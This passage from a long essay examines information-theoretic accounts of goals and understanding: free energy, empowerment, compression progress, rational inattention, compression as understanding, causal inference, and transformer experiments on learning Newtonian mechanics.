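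A low expectation of darkness is not enough to make this reply work. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among 128 daylight scenes. Darkness then has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, but each daylight scene has 7.0, because each is less probable than darkness. An animal that only minimised surprisal would still stay in the dark. Minimising expected free energy avoids this problem if the animal's preferences match its expectations and each scene tells it which of 128 states it is in. Going outside then gives it 7 bits of information and has an expected free energy of 0.01 bits, compared with 6.6 for staying in. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) give a similar answer to a later version of the objection in *Curious Inferences*, arguing that minimising expected free energy leads to curious actions, which take an agent out of dark rooms.

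Chris Thornton, the information theorist in the dialogue, has a deeper worry. If the animal has no substantive model, the principle makes a definite but foolish prediction. If the animal may have any model at all, the principle fits every animal, including those that live in caves, and seems true by definition. Friston accepts that it is a tautology and compares it with natural selection, calling the principle "just a characterization of biological systems that exist". His position is consistent, but it means that we can't use the principle to work out which model an animal has or what it will do.

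### Expectations as a utility function

The preference distribution plays much the same role as a utility function. Wei shows how to define it from a reward function, by making the preferred probability of each observation proportional to the exponential of its reward. Conversely, preferred probabilities imply relative values. The mouse that assigns a preferred probability of 0.8 to a crumb and 0.1 to a smell in effect values the crumb 3 bits more than the smell, which outweighs the 1 bit it would learn by sniffing.

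These preferences also can't be ordinary expectations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that natural selection has made some prior beliefs innate, such as an aversion to dehydration. If an animal revised these beliefs as it revises others, a long drought would teach it to expect thirst, and thirst would stop being surprising. So evolution has to keep experience from changing these beliefs, and they supply the goal. *Active inference* (2019) lists as an advantage that agents can learn their preferences from experience, which avoids the difficulty of designing a reward. But an agent that learns to prefer whatever it usually encounters may come to prefer something harmful.

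Expected free energy and expected utility differ in one respect. Suppose an agent can always see which state it is in, and its preference distribution gives a den 0.8 and a riverbank 0.2. An action that always leads to the den has an expected free energy of 0.32 bits, while one that leads to the den 80% of the time and to the riverbank otherwise has zero. Because active inference minimises expected free energy, the agent chooses the lottery. An agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery to its best outcome. Active inference adds a preference for variety and information to the agent's other preferences. Wei shows that multiplying the rewards by λ reduces the relative weight of information to 1/λ.

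The information term may also correct a fault in planning. A perfect planner needs no bonus for information, because its estimate of future reward already includes the value of what it will learn. The standard active inference planner does not account for how its beliefs will change as it acts. Wei proves that, under several assumptions, the bonus lowers the limit on how much reward this planner can lose. One assumption is that reward outweighs information, since otherwise the agent may keep learning instead of pursuing its task.

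In practice, researchers choose the preferences. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that work on active inference has given this choice hardly any attention, and that many experiments simply treat the environment's reward signal as the preferred observation. They compared four grid-world agents that differed in how strongly they preferred the goal and whether they had intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how the world worked.

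*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference agents often do about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. *AXIOM* (2025) reports that its agent outperformed popular reinforcement learning models on a new set of games when each had only 10,000 steps to learn. Its designers built the agent's model around objects and chose games that involve objects, so the result may come more from the object-based model than from free energy.

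### Empowerment

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed that an agent without a specific goal should keep its options open. They measured its options by treating its actions as messages that it sends to its own future sensors. If A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent senses afterwards, its empowerment is

max I(A;S), over all ways of choosing A

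This is the capacity of the channel from actions to sensations, meaning the most information that the channel can carry.

In their example, an agent on an endless grid can step in four directions or stay put. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Each sequence of moves always leads to the same cell, so I(A;S) equals the entropy of the final position. This is highest when every reachable cell is equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells. One step gives log2 5, or 2.3 bits, and five steps give log2 61, or 5.9 bits.

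Adding a fixed box to the grid reduces five-step empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box leaves only 58 cells within reach. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent and the box can end up in 221 different arrangements. If the agent can't sense the box, being able to push it adds no empowerment. A screen of random noise also adds none, because the agent's actions don't affect it.

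Maximising empowerment can lead to useful behaviour that nobody specified in advance. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect. Empowerment is then zero, so the agent has a reason to avoid predators. But Salge, Glackin and Polani acknowledge in *Empowerment* (2013) that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek a goal state that offers few options. For example, it would not walk into a dead end to fetch medicine. The designer also influences what the agent pursues by choosing its sensor, which determines the parts of the world the agent seeks to control (*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, 2026).

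Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that maximising a person's empowerment can prevent them from reaching their goals. In their example, a robot assists a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to reach it. If the robot helps, the person can reach any of the goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. If the robot instead blocks all four goals and provides a board of seven switches, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore provides the switches, although the person never reaches any goal.

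Adding the goal to the formula is not enough to fix this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider the mutual information between the person's goal and what happens. Suppose there are two possible goals, and the controls achieve the one the person wants 90% of the time and neither goal the rest of the time. The mutual information is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the controls, so that pursuing either goal can only bring about the other, the mutual information is still 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds. To tell the two cases apart, the robot needs to know which outcome satisfies which goal.

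Even so, empowerment often accompanies ability. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated it for language models that moved through grids, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, browsed the web and used software tools. They measured the information between the actions an agent took and its later states, instead of the maximum over all possible actions. This estimate required no information about goals or rewards, yet it correlated strongly with average task performance. The agents did have goals, because their prompts set them tasks, so the correlation suggests that influence on the world is a good sign of competence, but not that seeking influence produces competence.

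Empowerment has a clearer use when an agent increases someone else's options. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trained a programming assistant to increase the empowerment of the user, who supplies the goal, so that the assistant would leave important decisions to the user. Simulated programmers solved difficult problems almost three times as often with this assistant as with one trained in the ordinary way on examples.

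### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, has proposed rewarding an agent for getting better at compression. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) combines a compressor that keeps improving, a measure of its improvement and a planner that maximises the expected reward. When the agent learns something, the reward is

(bits for its history with the old compressor) − (bits for its history with the new one)

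This avoids the opposite trap to the dark room. An agent rewarded for novelty, in the sense of high surprisal, would watch a screen of random noise forever, because every frame is new and unpredictable. Suppose an agent can watch one of three screens:

| Screen | Bits per frame before learning | Bits per frame after learning | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
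| Film with unfamiliar patterns | 800 | 600 | 200 |

Given a choice between a blank screen, noise and a film, an agent that avoids surprisal chooses the blank screen, and one that seeks surprisal chooses the noise. An agent that seeks compression progress watches the film until it has nothing more to learn from it. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) describes such an agent as concentrating on what is "currently still uncompressible but will soon become compressible".

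The compressed length has to include the size of the compressor. Otherwise a large network could earn a reward by memorising old frames of noise, which would then take few bits to encode. Progress also depends on the learner. A screen of pseudorandom noise has a short description, but a learner with limited computation can't find it and would lose interest in the screen.

Experiments have confirmed that noise is a problem. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change channels. Agents rewarded for prediction error learned to reach the end of the maze much more slowly than they did without the television. Kuno Kim and colleagues reported in 2020 that an agent rewarded for an estimate of its learning progress focused on complex but learnable motion instead of noise. It also built a better model of its surroundings than agents with several other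 kinds of curiosity.

Schmidhuber's agent maximises a reward measured in bits. Its planner would work equally well if the reward were money, so compression gives the agent a goal but not the ability to pursue it. The goal is also narrow, because an agent with no other reward would keep watching an instructive film while its battery ran out.

### Bits as a cost

Other theories keep utility as the goal and treat information as a limited resource. The economist Christopher Sims introduced one such theory, rational inattention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumes that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. Someone with little attention to spare responds to news late or imprecisely, which may help to explain why prices and spending adjust slowly.

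Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun apply the same idea to decisions in general. Their *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) starts from the fact that finding the best action takes resources, which the standard theory of expected utility ignores. Let p0 be the probabilities with which an agent would choose its actions without deliberating, and p the probabilities after deliberation. The agent maximises

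E[U] − (1/β) D(p‖p0)

where U is the utility of the action and β sets how cheap deliberation is. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, give the solution, which in terms of utility is to choose each action with a probability proportional to p0 e^(βU).

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, worth 1 and 0, and would toss a coin by default. With β = 2, the weights are e² = 7.39 and 1, so the agent chooses the better action with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. The divergence from a coin toss is 0.47 bits. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the penalty per bit is 0.69/β, or 0.35 here. The agent's expected value minus the penalty is 0.88 − 0.16 = 0.72. Always choosing the better action would take a full bit and leave 0.65, while tossing the coin would leave 0.50.

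| β | Cost of one bit | Probability of the better action | Bits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

In the last row information is free, so the agent simply maximises expected utility. Rational inattention leads to the same pattern. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) shows that when information has a cost per bit, the best way to choose among a few options is partly random, and that the probabilities follow the same exponential rule under fairly simple assumptions. If two options are equally likely to be the one worth 1, the figures in the table still apply, but the bits now measure how much the person learns about which option is better.

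If the two payoffs change places, the agent chooses the other action with probability 0.88, and the choice still requires 0.47 bits. The number of bits determines how closely the agent pursues the goal set by its utilities. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) explains that active inference instead combines utilities and prior probabilities in a single preferred distribution, so one can't adjust them separately.

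The KL divergence is a crude measure of effort. Choosing one of 32 equally likely chess moves takes 5 bits, whether the move is an obvious recapture or the result of an hour's analysis. Ortega and Braun base their measure on thermodynamics, since any decision-maker is a physical system, but their theory does not count the steps of computation in the search.

The formula has nevertheless proved useful in training AI systems. When developers train a language model on human ratings, they often maximise the predicted rating minus a penalty for the KL divergence from the original model. Without the penalty, the model can drift into strange text that scores well but people don't like. Massoli and colleagues similarly penalise a model for the bits it uses in long chains of reasoning.

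## Whether compression amounts to understanding

Most theories of action needed a goal that the measure of information did not supply. Compression seems to account better for understanding, because a scientist who explains many facts with a few principles has shortened the description of those facts. Hutter and Sutskever argue only that a good enough predictor of text must understand it. Some writers go further and argue that understanding is compression.

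### Theories as short programs

In *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002), Gregory Chaitin, one of the three inventors of Kolmogorov complexity, treats a scientific theory as a program that calculates observations, and concludes that "understanding is compression". In his account, the shorter of two programs with the same output is the better theory, and a program as long as the observations explains nothing. In an essay for *Inference*, he credits Leibniz with this last point and compares such a theory to paying off a ten-dollar debt by borrowing another ten dollars.

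Chaitin also requires the program to reproduce the data exactly, which works better for the digits of π than for measurements. The Bactra Review of *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that this allows too few kinds of description for science. "Each toss is independent and lands heads half the time" is a good theory of a thousand coin tosses, although it doesn't specify the result of each one. The minimum description length principle avoids the problem by counting both the bits needed to state the theory and the bits needed to record what the theory leaves to chance.

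The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld applies that principle to a person's mental representations. *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) argues that one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. Usefulness depends on context. For example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses would not help a student in an exam.

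Wilkenfeld's main example is a student who memorised a long logic proof word for word and would have been lost if they had forgotten one step in the middle. An experienced logician remembers the outline and a few general methods, and rebuilds the rest. On the morning of the exam, the student may be able to recite more of the proof than the logician can, but the logician can derive much more from what they remember.

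### A program that its user cannot interpret

Suppose a harbour clerk has a 5,000-bit program that prints the height of the tide for every hour of the year. Stored directly, to the nearest centimetre, the 8,760 heights would take about 10 bits each, or some 88,000 bits. The clerk types in a date, reads off the height and tells ships when to sail, but doesn't know what the program's variables stand for or that the moon affects the tides.

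By Chaitin's standard, the program is a good theory of the tides. Chaitin adds that laws are of no value if they are too complicated for people to comprehend, but the program's length is not the clerk's problem. The tide program also stores very little, so a defender of compression cannot dismiss this case the way they dismiss Block's machine, which stores every conversation.

Wilkenfeld considers a similar case. Someone who only knows which button starts a program understands little, because the computer, not the person, turns the short representation into answers. Now suppose the clerk memorises the program and carries it out with pencil and paper. The clerk then has both the representation and the process, and can produce every number the harbour needs. Wilkenfeld's definition seems to imply that the clerk understands the tides, at least when tide tables are all that anyone wants.

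An oceanographer could also work out what would happen if engineers built a barrage across the bay. Wilkenfeld can fairly reply that the context often calls for answers like this, which the clerk can't generate. But that reply relies on a choice of questions, which has to come from outside the measure of length, like the target in the information bottleneck. Wilkenfeld argues for keeping compression in the definition because someone who can derive whole new proofs from a theory understands it better than someone who can derive one new consequence. So how much a person can derive relative to what they have stored must matter. This is a good argument that compression is part of understanding, but it doesn't show that compression is all of it.

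The definition also has to exclude short descriptions that people find hard to use. Logicians can write all of propositional logic with a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". The resulting system needs fewer connectives than the usual one but is much harder to understand. Wilkenfeld answers that most people know it only by rote, and that only compression a human mind can unpack should count. The length of a description then depends on the person's own vocabulary, as it did in Feldman's experiments on categories. A later account, *Compressing Graphs*, keeps compression but represents what a person understands as a network, to reflect the idea that understanding involves seeing how things are connected.

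### Signals that cannot be false

The clerk also lacks any idea of what the numbers are about. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to engineering, and the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to recover it from the same theory. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from the fact that Shannon's quantities are averages. One can average how many bits two messages carry, but the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married have no average content. Dretske therefore defines the content of a single signal. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

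P(s is F | r, k) = 1

where k is what the receiver already knows, and k alone doesn't make it certain. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty.

This is a strict standard. A signal that is right nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits about a yes-or-no question, but by Dretske's definition it never carries the information that the answer is yes. Dretske gives three reasons for requiring certainty rather than a lower probability such as 90%. With a 90% threshold, a signal that made two facts each 91% probable but their combination only 83% probable would carry the information that each is true but not that both are. Information could also be lost along a chain of messages that each passed it on with 91% reliability. Finally, knowing that a ball was drawn from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones is not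 enough to know that it is red.

It follows that information can't be false. Someone who sees a fox on a dark night and takes it for a dog has a false belief, so a belief can't simply be a state that carries information.

Dretske's solution is that a belief gets its content from learning. While a child learns to recognise dogs, a brain state comes to occur only when a dog is present, and so acquires the function of carrying that information. If the same state later occurs when no dog is there, it fails to perform that function, and the child has a false belief.

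Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, found a gap in this account. Suppose a fox in poor light would have produced the same state during the lessons, although no fox came by. Then the state never guaranteed that a dog was present, only that a dog or a fox in poor light was, so the later belief about the fox counts as true. Slater's thesis on Fodor and Dretske, *Naturalizing Semantics*, concludes that the appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible and finds problems in Fodor's own theory too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that any theory of this kind has to separate the causes that fix a thought's meaning from those that don't. A blow to the head might make someone think of dogs, but the thought isn't about blows to the head. The dispute continues, and Rupert's *Representation and mental representation* (2018) defends an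 account partly inspired by Dretske's.

Code length doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones. *Epistemology & Information* points out that a computer stores and retrieves "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy" in exactly the same way. A language model gives the first a shorter code because people write it far more often, but a good predictor of human text also learns common errors. Defenders of compression can answer that a false sentence usually conflicts with other text, such as maps and railway timetables, so a model that has the facts right can encode that text in fewer bits. This reply works for scattered errors but not for those that nearly everyone shares.

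### One distribution and two causes

Wilkenfeld does not make causal knowledge a condition of understanding, since mathematics has no causes and people can understand the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand largely through its consequences. But anyone who wants to change something needs to know what causes what. Suppose a clinic finds that its patients divide as follows:

| | Low mood | Normal mood |
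|---|---|---|
| Sleeps badly | 45% | 5% |
| Sleeps well | 15% | 35% |

A statistician can write this distribution in two ways. If X is sleep and Y is mood, then

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first form, half the patients sleep badly, and 90% of those have low mood, compared with 30% of the others. In the second, 60% of patients have low mood, and 75% of those sleep badly, compared with 12.5% of the others. The record of a patient with both problems takes 1 + 0.152 bits to encode in the first form and 0.737 + 0.415 bits in the second, which is 1.152 bits either way. The average over all patients is 1.675 bits in both forms.

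The two forms become different theories once we read them as causal, with the first factor as the cause:

| Treatment | If bad sleep causes low mood | If low mood causes bad sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sleeps well | 30% have low mood | 60% have low mood, as before |
| Everyone's mood is normal | 50% sleep badly, as before | 12.5% sleep badly |

A doctor with a safe sleeping pill needs to know which column is right, but compressing the clinic's records perfectly gives no reason to prefer either. The usual statistical methods for finding causes don't help either, because they rely on which variables are independent of each other, and here there are only two variables, which are dependent.

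### Whether the true direction has the shorter description

The two causal directions tie on the bits needed to encode the data, so Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, compare the bits needed to describe the model. They argue that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect arise independently, so knowing one should not help to describe the other. Describing the two separately then gives the shortest description of the whole. If the model reverses cause and effect, its two parts usually share information, and separate descriptions repeat it.

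Their example has a binary variable that shifts a normal distribution. Suppose a heater is on half the time, and the temperature of a room is normally distributed around 24 degrees when it is on and around 16 when it is off, with a standard deviation of 1. In the causal direction, a description needs only a fair coin and a normal curve that moves by 8 degrees. In the other direction, it starts with a distribution of temperatures that has two humps, at 16 and 24. Then it gives the probability that the heater is on at temperature t:

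1 / (1 + e^(−8(t − 20)))

The 20 is the midpoint between the humps, and the 8 is the distance between them divided by the variance. Someone who already has the humps can work out both numbers, so sending them wastes bits. Janzing and Schölkopf add that if the temperature caused the heater's state, the two humps would have no explanation.

The argument depends on strong assumptions, including that there is no hidden common cause, such as chronic pain that both disrupts sleep and lowers mood. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) also assumes that the joint distribution is known and computable. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) notes that nobody can ever determine that distribution completely. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so in practice researchers use simpler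 substitutes, such as checking whether the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise. The 2009 paper describes this method's results on real data as quite encouraging.

The argument does not work for two yes-or-no variables because they have too little structure. With the clinic's figures, which form looks simpler depends on the notation. In decimals, the first form uses 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, with three digits after the points, and the second uses 0.6, 0.75 and 0.125, with six, so the first looks simpler. As fractions, the first uses 1/2, 9/10 and 3/10, with eight digits in all, and the second uses 3/5, 3/4 and 1/8, with six, so the second looks simpler.

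Janzing and Schölkopf apply the same reasoning to single objects. If two essays compress much better together than apart, one writer probably copied from the other or both copied from a third, unless the shared part is something anyone would write. If one essay is encrypted, no efficient test is likely to detect the resemblance without the key.

### Learning causes from change

A second argument relies on conditions that change. In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) consider a learner that predicts a yes-or-no label from one of two features. One feature always matches the label. The other matches it in some settings and is its opposite in others, and the learner can't tell which setting it is in. If the two kinds of setting are equally common, a learner that relies on the changeable feature needs one bit to encode each label, or 1,000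 bits for 1,000 labels. A learner that uses the stable feature with Laplace's rule needs about 10 bits for all 1,000.

The first learner could instead store a correction for each setting. If each correction takes 50 bits and a more complicated but stable rule takes 1,000, storing corrections takes fewer bits only when there are fewer than 20 settings. Dittrich and Kinne therefore expect efficient compressors to switch to stable rules as their environment becomes more varied.

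The clinic example shows how stable rules can be causal. Suppose that bad sleep does cause low mood, and a new motorway raises the share of bad sleepers from 50% to 80%. That is the only number that changes in the causal form, which predicts mood from sleep, whereas all three numbers change in the form that predicts sleep from mood: the share of patients with low mood rises from 60% to 78%, the share of low-mood patients who sleep badly from 75% to 92%, and the share of other patients who sleep badly from 12.5% to 36%. After many such changes, a learner that uses the causal form will have needed fewer bits for updates.

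This needs changes that affect one mechanism at a time, as the motorway does. Dittrich and Kinne say that compression alone does not identify causes from passive observation. A hidden common cause that never varies can produce a perfectly stable correlation, and so can a quirk of the camera that took all the pictures. Changes to a single mechanism work like experiments that someone else ran, and compression gives the learner a reason to notice them.

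### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of force that also covers tides and falling stones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits would also get from the orbits to the law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 billion tokens of position data. The network had 109 million parameters. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from repeating the last position.

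To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues examined its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern it tends to assume when extrapolating from few data. By the no-free-lunch theorems, no bias suits every possible rule, so a network that has learned Newton's mechanics should favour rules that depend on the state of the system in that theory, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 data sets of 100 examples each, in which the value to predict was a simple function of the state. They trained a separate copy of the network on each set and compared the copies' predictions on new orbits with those of a simple model that received the state directly. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

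They also trained the network to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m1m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the masses and r is the distance. Then they ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions, on five samples of solar systems:

| Sample | Formula that best fits the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m2) |
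| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m1)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple model that received the true state.

That comparison is a little unfair. A planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's mass, so the mass is hard to infer from a record of positions, and the force can't be calculated without it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two forces from each test orbit in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which do affect the motion. The forces it predicted fitted m1/e^r, which is also wrong, so the missing masses can't fully explain the error.

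A transformer trained on the board game Othello gave a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The networks also tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same moves. That is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards only predicting the next move. Still, they had learned something about the board. A transformer already trained on Othello moves judged which side had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

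### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the planetary failure to the design of the network and its training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins start out as unrelated symbols, and even after training the network represented positions only imprecisely. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training.

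The network now predicted well but still did not rely on forces. When it had a memory of 100 positions, a linear readout of its internal activity explained 99.8% of the variation in measurements of the ellipse's shape and about 90% of the variation in the force. When Liu and colleagues cut the memory to two positions, the figures were about 90% for the ellipse and 99.9% for the force.

Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines acceleration. If Δt is the time between observations,

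next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

In the units Liu and colleagues use, a planet on a circular orbit might be at (0.980, −0.199) and, 0.2 time units later, at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity accelerates it towards the sun at 1 unit, which shifts that position by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, so it arrives at (0.980, 0.199). A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to calculate the pull to predict the next position.

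This is good evidence that a generic transformer can represent forces, but it does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the network and did not test how the network extrapolates on new tasks. Their simulated sun also always has the same mass. If the mass varied, as it does in the original experiment, the network would need at least three positions instead of two to determine how strong the pull is.

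The network with the long memory also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their loss would therefore pick the one that represents forces less well. The researchers got a Newtonian network by restricting its memory, which they knew to do because they already had the form of Newton's law.

Defenders of compression can reply that the size of the network was left out of both experiments. At two bytes per parameter, the transformer of Vafa and colleagues takes up 218 megabytes, while a program that simulates Newton's law takes a few lines. By Chaitin's standard the transformer is a bad theory, and its failure to compress explains its failure to understand. The reply is sound, but Kepler's laws also fit into a short program, which would print the same orbits. Including the law of force would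 shorten the description only if the data covered things that ellipses don't, such as falling stones, tides or the pull between planets, which the simulation left out.

Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, build the preference for short theories into the system. Their network is given pairs of observations, from before and after a change, and has to explain each change as a sequence of basic operations that it learns on its own, such as "rotate" or "move left". A penalty that grows with each step makes it keep the shortest sequence that reproduces the result accurately. A theory passes the test if the sequence inferred from one pair also works on a different starting observation. The network passed this test on combinations of operations it had never seen, including some longer than any in its training. Here too the designers supplied a good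 deal by deciding that a theory is a sequence of reusable operations.

### Evidence from larger models

Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force test to three 2025 large language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked for the rest. It described the orbit but did not say the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were simpler than those fitted to the transformer's predictions but still wrong.

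The sample prompt contained the inverse-square pattern, since multiplying either of the first two known values by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212. The models' training text certainly included Newton's law, so the test measures whether they recognised a case of it in a list of unlabelled numbers. The test is weak evidence about what language models understand, because it covered only five solar systems and the models had no training on the task. All three models are also now several generations old.
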